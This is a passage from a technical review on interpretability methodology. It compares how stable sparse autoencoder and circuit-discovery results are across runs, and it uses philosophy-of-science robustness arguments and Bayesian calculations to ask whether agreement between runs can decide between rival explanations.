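The rows of C are the fixed cluster centres. Training adjusts W, whose rows contain non-negative weights that sum to 1. The relaxed version also learns a small correction Λ, which lets each feature move a limited distance away from the averages.

On the image model DINOv2, the relaxed version raised the mean matched cosine from 0.542 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder to 0.927, while the explained variance hardly changed (89.5% and 89.3%). An older method, convex non-negative matrix factorisation, was about as stable at 0.933 but explained only 55% of the variance.

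Some of this stability may come from the starting point. In the published pseudocode, W starts as the identity matrix, so each feature starts at the cluster centre with the same index. If the runs shared one set of centres, their dictionaries started out identical, much like autoencoders with a shared seed. Repeating the clustering with a new seed for each run would remove this advantage.

The archetypal features also resemble each other more. Based on the reported stable rank (a measure of how evenly vectors spread over directions), the most common direction accounts for about 17% of the average feature's squared length in the archetypal dictionary, compared with about 0.7% in the TopK dictionary. Even wrongly matched features can therefore have a fairly high cosine similarity, so a fair comparison would need the cosine similarity expected by chance in each dictionary.

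The outside tests are more thorough than for most of these methods, and the archetypal version does better on them overall. One test compares the dictionary with the directions an image classifier uses for its classes. With 32,000 features on a ConvNeXt network, the mean cosine between a class direction and the nearest feature was 0.17 for TopK and 0.56 for the relaxed version. With only 512 features, however, the relaxed version scored below TopK.

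In the other test, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20. They trained autoencoders with one feature per object and checked whether a single feature could detect each object. On DINOv2, accuracy rose from 81% for TopK to 94%. Always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set, so TopK did little better than that on the larger sets. The cluster centres alone scored 77%, which suggests that closeness to the data is not enough by itself.

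It is unclear whether these gains extend to language models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal autoencoders on text and could not get competitive reconstruction.

### Putting features in order

Wang and colleagues change the loss so that the order of the features matters. Their ordered autoencoder is trained to reconstruct each activation from the first feature alone, then from the first two, and so on up to the full dictionary. Matryoshka autoencoders also do this, but only for a few dictionary sizes. Earlier features are used in more of these reconstructions, so training puts the most useful features first.

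The stability score ignores order, so fixing the order can raise it only if training also learns different features. In the synthetic test with 100 true vectors, it did:

| Autoencoder | Agreement between seeds | Agreement with the true dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 |
| Matryoshka, fixed sizes | 0.538 | 0.502 |
| Matryoshka, random sizes | 0.531 | 0.480 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 |

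Runs of the ordinary and Matryoshka autoencoders agreed with each other more than with the truth, which suggests that they shared errors. Song and colleagues expect agreement to be a lower bound on recovery in practice, but in these cases it was higher than recovery. Runs of the ordered autoencoders agreed with each other less than with the truth. If their errors were unrelated, two runs with recovery of 0.814 should agree at about 0.814², or 0.66, which is almost exactly the observed value. The 0.09 gain in agreement greatly understates the 0.34 gain in recovery.

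On real activations, the benefit was limited to the early features. On Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 4,096 features, the ordered version was more stable than the random Matryoshka version up to a point between the 1,024th and 2,048th feature. Its average stability over the whole dictionary was lower than that of both Matryoshka versions. It also reconstructed activations slightly less well, so Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints with similar losses.

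They also give a real example of features that matched across runs because they had learned very little. They trained ordered autoencoders on Pythia-70M with the same seed but two different collections of text. Agreement over the full dictionary was 0.8, much higher than with different seeds, because the late features had hardly moved from their shared starting weights.

### Changing the activation, dictionary and encoder

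Nelson and colleagues designed their identifiable sparse autoencoder (iSAE) to remove the obstacles they identified in their theory. They made three successive changes to an ordinary TopK autoencoder.

The first change allows negative feature strengths and keeps the k strengths furthest from zero, so one feature can represent both directions of a line. The second adds a penalty on features that are not perpendicular. For each input, it covers the set S of the 2k features with the largest strengths before the cut to k:

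penalty = (1/|S|) · Σ cos²(dᵢ, dⱼ) over all i ≠ j in S

On Pythia-160M, the penalty fell from 0.183 to 0.114. For k = 40, random vectors in 768 dimensions would have a penalty of about 0.10, so the features likely to be active together became almost as spread out as random vectors.

The third change replaces the single-step encoder with one that revises its answer five times:

new z = keep the k largest of (Sz + W(x − b))

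Here S is a learned matrix, not the set above, that determines how the previous code influences the next one. This encoder can lower a feature's strength because a similar feature is already active, whereas an ordinary encoder scores each feature separately.

On synthetic data built from 4,096 random vectors, all three changes together raised the mean matched cosine from 0.606 to 0.999 and the overlap of active features from 0.113 to 0.997. The reconstruction error fell from 0.447 to 0.001. Nelson and colleagues report how well the runs agreed with each other but not how closely they matched the true dictionary. Given the uniqueness theorem, an error this close to zero suggests that the runs recovered that dictionary.

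The results on real activations were quite different:

| Version | Pythia-160M: error | Matched cosine | Overlap of active features | DINOv2: error | Matched cosine | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| Penalty added | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
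| Five-step encoder added | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

Allowing negative strengths produced most of the gain in stability but made reconstruction slightly worse. The penalty made the dictionaries a little less stable on both networks and improved the overlap of active features only on DINOv2. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error of any version but was less stable than the TopK autoencoder that Nelson and colleagues started from, so choosing by stability would rule it out.

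Tests on Pythia-160M did not show which version is better. All four detected labelled concepts about equally well, with accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909. The five-step version best preserved the network's own predictions. TopK removed spurious correlations best, scoring 0.381, compared with 0.293 to 0.348 for the others. Nelson and colleagues point out that this last test may favour TopK because the test removes a concept by setting its feature to zero. In an autoencoder that allows negative strengths, zero may lie between two opposite meanings instead of marking a concept as absent.

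## Whether agreement can decide between rival explanations

When other tests cannot distinguish between two explanations, a researcher might prefer the one that reappears in every run. Whether this is justified depends on how strongly agreement across runs supports an explanation. Nearly everyone in this literature wants stable results, but they disagree about what stability shows.

### What researchers take agreement to show

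Based on their synthetic tests, Song and colleagues call their matching score a reliable proxy for recovering true features. They also treat agreement as a precondition for finding canonical features, because a list that changes with every run cannot be unique. Some of their reasons for valuing agreement are practical. If features match across runs, researchers can reuse the explanations they wrote for an earlier dictionary. And when a laboratory trains on private data that outsiders cannot inspect, a feature that appears in every run is more credible than one that appears once.

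Nelson and colleagues claim only that agreement between runs is a "pre-requisite" for recovering the truth. Geometry supports this. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.9 with the same true vector, each lies within 26 degrees of it, so they lie within 52 degrees of each other and their cosine is at least 0.62. If their cosine is lower, at least one of them is more than 26 degrees from that true vector. But a high cosine between them doesn't show that either is close to the true vector, because runs can share an error.

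Paulo and Belrose doubt that there is a single true dictionary to recover. They regard features only as a useful way of dividing up activations. On this view, agreement makes results easier to reuse but does not bring them closer to a correct list of features.

For circuits, Méloux and colleagues say instability may be a symptom of non-identifiability but does not prove it. They suggest that future methods should return a probability distribution over circuits, and they describe the circuits found from resampled prompts as a first approximation to that distribution. This approximation could easily be misread, because a circuit that appears in 90 of 100 resamples does not therefore have a 90% chance of being right. The program that always stops at the first perfect XOR circuit would give that circuit a probability of 1, although 84 others are just as accurate.

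Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish whether different methods converge on equivalent features from whether any method recovers the true ones, and consider convergence easier to study. They argue that evidence usually identifies an equivalence class, a set of explanations that the available tests cannot tell apart. Their example is a pair of iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. Ten more weighings would agree with each other but still not show which filing is magnetised.

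### Robustness in the philosophy of science

Philosophers call a result robust if scientists obtain it in several different ways. The idea draws heavily on *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966). Every model of predators and prey contains false simplifications, so a biologist cannot tell from one model whether a result depends on them. Levins proposed comparing models that share a biological assumption but simplify differently. If they all give the same result, that result probably does not depend on any one simplification.

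The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to experiments and measurements and added a calculation, which Schupbach restates in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. If n methods err independently, each with probability p, the probability that all of them are wrong is pⁿ. Three such methods that are each wrong 20% of the time would all be wrong at once 0.8% of the time.

The calculation depends on independence, but Orzack and Sober (1993) object in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* that Levins's procedure rules this out by requiring the models to share an assumption. They allow that a result must be true if every model in a set implies it and researchers know that one of the models is true, but modellers rarely know this. Levins replied in 1993 that he had been describing model building as a process, which formal analysis misrepresents by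 treating it as static. *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* likewise interprets him as not proposing a method that guarantees truth.

The objection applies to sparse autoencoders. If the TopK, ReLU and JumpReLU versions all find the same feature, then by Levins's reasoning the feature does not depend on the activation function, which is the simplification that varied. It may still depend on their shared assumption that activations are sparse sums of fixed vectors, which the agreement does not test. Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* reaches a related conclusion about models in general, that their agreement can support a claim about the world only when the right indirect links connect the claim to other evidence.

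Schupbach drops the requirement of independence. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid. The botanist Robert Brown first saw it in one kind of pollen in 1827, then in other pollens and finally in powdered minerals. These experiments were far from independent, since Brown used the same liquid and much the same equipment throughout. But each one eliminated an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. Motion in other pollens ruled out the shape of the first pollen as the cause, and motion in minerals ruled out a vital force in living matter.

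On Schupbach's account, a new detection strengthens a hypothesis if the hypothesis predicts that the result will appear again and a rival that could explain all the earlier results predicts that it will not. The new test may resemble the old ones in every other respect. A result's sensitivity to a change in method can be just as informative as its robustness. For example, early electron microscopists saw baglike structures called mesosomes in bacteria, and biologists later concluded that they were artefacts because their presence depended on how the sample was prepared.

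Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Brown's but argues that it fails for many comparisons of models. A scale shows a certain weight because the object has that weight and the scale works. Likewise, the truth of a result explains why several models produce it only if the models are also adequate for detecting it. Harris concludes that the account does not apply when the models make incompatible assumptions about the system and the hypothesis is that their shared result holds in that system.

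In interpretability, activation patching is close to an experiment because the researcher changes the network and observes what happens. A sparse autoencoder is closer to a model, and different versions can make incompatible assumptions, such as whether a feature can have a negative strength.

### The probabilities

Suppose two explanations, A and B, seem equally likely at first, and a discovery method tends to favour A. It returns A with probability 0.9 if A is right and with probability 0.8 if B is right. The ratio of these probabilities, called the Bayes factor, measures how strongly the result favours A:

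0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125

This raises the probability of A only from 50% to 53%. How much further reruns can raise it depends on whether the method's tendency is a fixed bias. If it is, a method that returned A once will return A every time, so ten agreeing runs are exactly as likely as one. A researcher who treated the runs as independent would instead multiply the factor by itself ten times:

| Evidence | Probability if A is right | Probability if B is right | Bayes factor for A |
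|---|---|---|---|
| One run of the biased method | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 |
| Ten agreeing runs, fixed bias | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 |
| Ten agreeing runs, treated as independent | 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 | 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11 | 3.2 |
| One run of another method with independent errors | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 |

The mistaken calculation gives A a probability of 76%, when it should still be 53%. A single run of the other method raises the probability from 50% to 82%, or to 84% when combined with the biased method's result. The other method does better partly because its errors are independent and partly because it rarely returns A when B is right. If it shared the biased method's errors completely, its agreement would add no evidence.

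Schupbach's measure of explanatory power gives the same ordering. For a hypothesis h and a result e, it is

(P(h | e) − P(h | not e)) / (P(h | e) + P(h | not e))

and it runs from −1 to 1. The hypothesis that A is right has a power of 0.23 over the biased method's result and 0.76 over the other method's. Schupbach's conditions call for a value close to 1, and another run with a fixed bias has no power at all, because its result is certain in advance.

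A result that goes against a method's bias is more informative than one that fits it. If the biased method returns B, the factor is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 in favour of B, compared with 1.125 for its usual answer. For example, EAP-IG tends to select the same MLP blocks for every task, so finding them in a new circuit is weak evidence about that task. Finding an attention head that EAP-IG rarely selects would be stronger evidence.

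Researchers usually do not know whether a method has a fixed bias. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it always returns A, and that otherwise each run independently has a 90% chance of being right. One result of A then multiplies the odds of A by 3.3, and two agreeing results multiply them by 4.1. But ten agreeing results multiply them by only 2.4, and twenty by 1.5. A method that errs 10% of the time should give at least one wrong answer in ten runs about 65% of the time, so a long unbroken series suggests that the method would have returned A anyway. The numbers are invented, but they show that many agreeing runs can be weaker evidence than a few.

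To use any of these formulas, a researcher needs to know how often the method returns A when B is right. Researchers can estimate this rate with synthetic activations and compiled networks, but the estimate may not carry over to language models, where nobody has measured the rate.

Agreement between runs cannot decide between A and B if they fit every possible observation equally well, because they then predict the same amount of agreement and the Bayes factor is exactly 1. Agreement can favour A only if the method is more likely to return A when A is right than when B is, and in that case the two explanations were not completely tied. If they are tied only on the tests run so far, agreement can be new evidence. For example, two circuits may be equally faithful, but another method may be more likely to find the first when the first is right than when the second is.

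### What seeds, prompts, settings and methods can rule out

Schupbach's account suggests judging a rerun by what it could have ruled out:

| What changes | What agreement counts against | What could still produce the result |
|---|---|---|
| Seed of a sparse autoencoder | An accident of the starting weights | The training text, the sparsity level, the architecture |
| Sample of prompts | An accident of which prompts the researcher drew | The templates, the type of corruption, errors in the scoring method |
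| Ablation or metric | An effect of that one choice | The prompts, the choice of components as units |
| Discovery method | An approximation or search order specific to one method | Anything the methods have in common |

Changing the seed is therefore a good test of one narrow claim, that a feature is not an accident of its starting weights. The features that reappeared in at least 95% of the runs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* are not such accidents. The experiment with a randomised network tested another rival explanation, that the features come from the text alone. There, as with the mesosomes, the informative result was that the features failed to reappear.

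Agreement can also come from a cause the researcher has not noticed, such as the shared seed in Gemma Scope. Comparing neighbouring layers did not rule out the shared seed, which was the most important rival explanation.

**Circuit methods** have more in common than their descriptions suggest. If ACDC, EAP and methods that learn which edges to keep, such as Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, all find an edge, it is unlikely to be an artefact of ACDC's testing order or of EAP's linear approximation. But in typical use they all:

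- divide the network into the same attention heads and MLP blocks
- judge edges by the output of a network with other activations ablated
- use prompts from the same few templates
- look for a small set of edges that is enough for the task.

A mechanism spread thinly over thousands of edges could escape all of them.

Méloux and colleagues point out that the best alternatives to EAP mostly rely on the same causal measure of importance. With any estimator, small fluctuations also produce different circuits when a method combines its scores over a limited set of prompts and then keeps or drops each edge. Edge Pruning and DiscoGP fit this description less well because training adjusts all their on-off switches together, but they still depend on a limited set of prompts and must eventually keep or drop each edge.

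Sparse autoencoders have even more in common. Nearly all versions reward sparse reconstruction, rebuild activations from a fixed list of vectors, use a single-step encoder and train on similar text. Several architectures can therefore make the same errors that favouring sparsity encourages, such as a "jazz" feature that absorbs "music". Agreement with a method that does not rely on sparsity would be better evidence. One option is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a labelled concept from activations. But a probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the network uses it.

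Methods that differ more also tend to disagree more. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga has argued that such disagreement is usual in science and that appeals to robustness do little to resolve it. On indirect object identification, for example, most of EAP-IG's highest-ranked components are heads from the hand-built circuit, but none of contextual decomposition's are. Counting runs would not settle such a conflict. In the worked example, if the biased method returns A ten times and the independent method returns B once, the evidence still favours B by a factor of about 7.

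Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, start from the principle that researchers should ask how far an interpretation depends on their method of measurement before drawing any conclusion about a mechanism.

### When disagreement counts and when it does not

Agreement between runs cannot prove that an explanation is unique, though one good rival is enough to refute that claim. It is easy to claim uniqueness by accident. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. In a common example, a patching experiment shows that a circuit is sufficient, but the text then calls it "the" circuit. They stress that much of this mismatch reflects unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

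Disagreement does not always count against an explanation. One of the runs may have failed, for instance by stopping at a much higher loss. Two dictionaries too small to hold every true feature may contain different subsets of them, which counts against the dictionaries' completeness but not against any single feature. The two results may also answer different questions. In their 2025 study of small networks, Méloux and colleagues call explanations incompatible only if they share a goal and a way of simplifying the network but describe different computations. By that standard, the zero-ablation and resample-ablation circuits of a compiled program are compatible.

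Two results may also describe the same structure in different terms. Individual features can change from run to run while the subspace they span stays the same. Joshi and colleagues show that whether this matters depends on the use, by listing how precisely researchers need to identify a representation for different tasks. Knowing the subspace that holds a concept may be enough to steer a network, but editing one piece of knowledge requires knowing the individual features.

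Hu and colleagues suggest more generally that if components vary but a higher-level description stays the same, the stable explanation may lie at the higher level. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but agreement is also easier to get with a coarser description. Mahale's largest random circuits always led to the same statement about GPT-2, but that statement explained nothing. A higher-level explanation therefore needs to pass a test that it could have failed.

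Agreement can come close to establishing uniqueness in a few cases. An exhaustive search can show that only one candidate passes, as happened in fewer than 2% of the small networks in which Méloux and colleagues tried to place known algorithms. A theorem can guarantee that all good enough solutions coincide, if its assumptions about the data hold. A determined search for a rival provides weaker evidence than either, but its failure is informative if similar searches have succeeded elsewhere. In all of these cases, most of the support comes from excluding the alternatives. Ordinary reruns exclude few of them, because they return only the explanations that the method tends to find.

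### Other reasons to prefer an explanation

Two research groups can each reproduce their own results and still contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case in which Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues studied the same algorithmic task and gave seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but proposed inconsistent mechanisms. Rerunning either analysis would not show which is wrong.

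Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Stability across runs is not among them. Their list does include consistency, but this means freedom from logical contradiction. The properties they consider most useful for choosing between explanations are:

- simplicity
- fruitfulness, the probability that the explanation gives to observations that were not available when researchers devised it
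- being hard to vary, which means that no small change would improve the explanation's balance of accuracy and complexity.

They measure that balance, for an explanation E, as

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

When two explanations are equally accurate, only complexity is left to separate them, and which one is simpler can depend on how researchers measure complexity. Counting an explanation's parts, measuring the length of its description and finding the shortest program that generates it may rank explanations differently. In Méloux and colleagues' small networks, simplicity did not single out one explanation either.

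Fruitfulness is more promising because researchers can design new observations to separate the rivals. With two circuits, for example, they could take the intact network and corrupt the edges found in only one of the circuits. If the observed result has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.2 under B, that single experiment favours A by a factor of 4.5, as much as the independent method did.

Some researchers may not need to choose between rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues (2025) discuss a pragmatic standard under which an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or allow people to control it. Several incompatible explanations could meet this standard. Agreement between runs would still matter for reproducing and reusing results, but a researcher could keep an explanation that appeared in only one run, as long as its predictions held up on new inputs.
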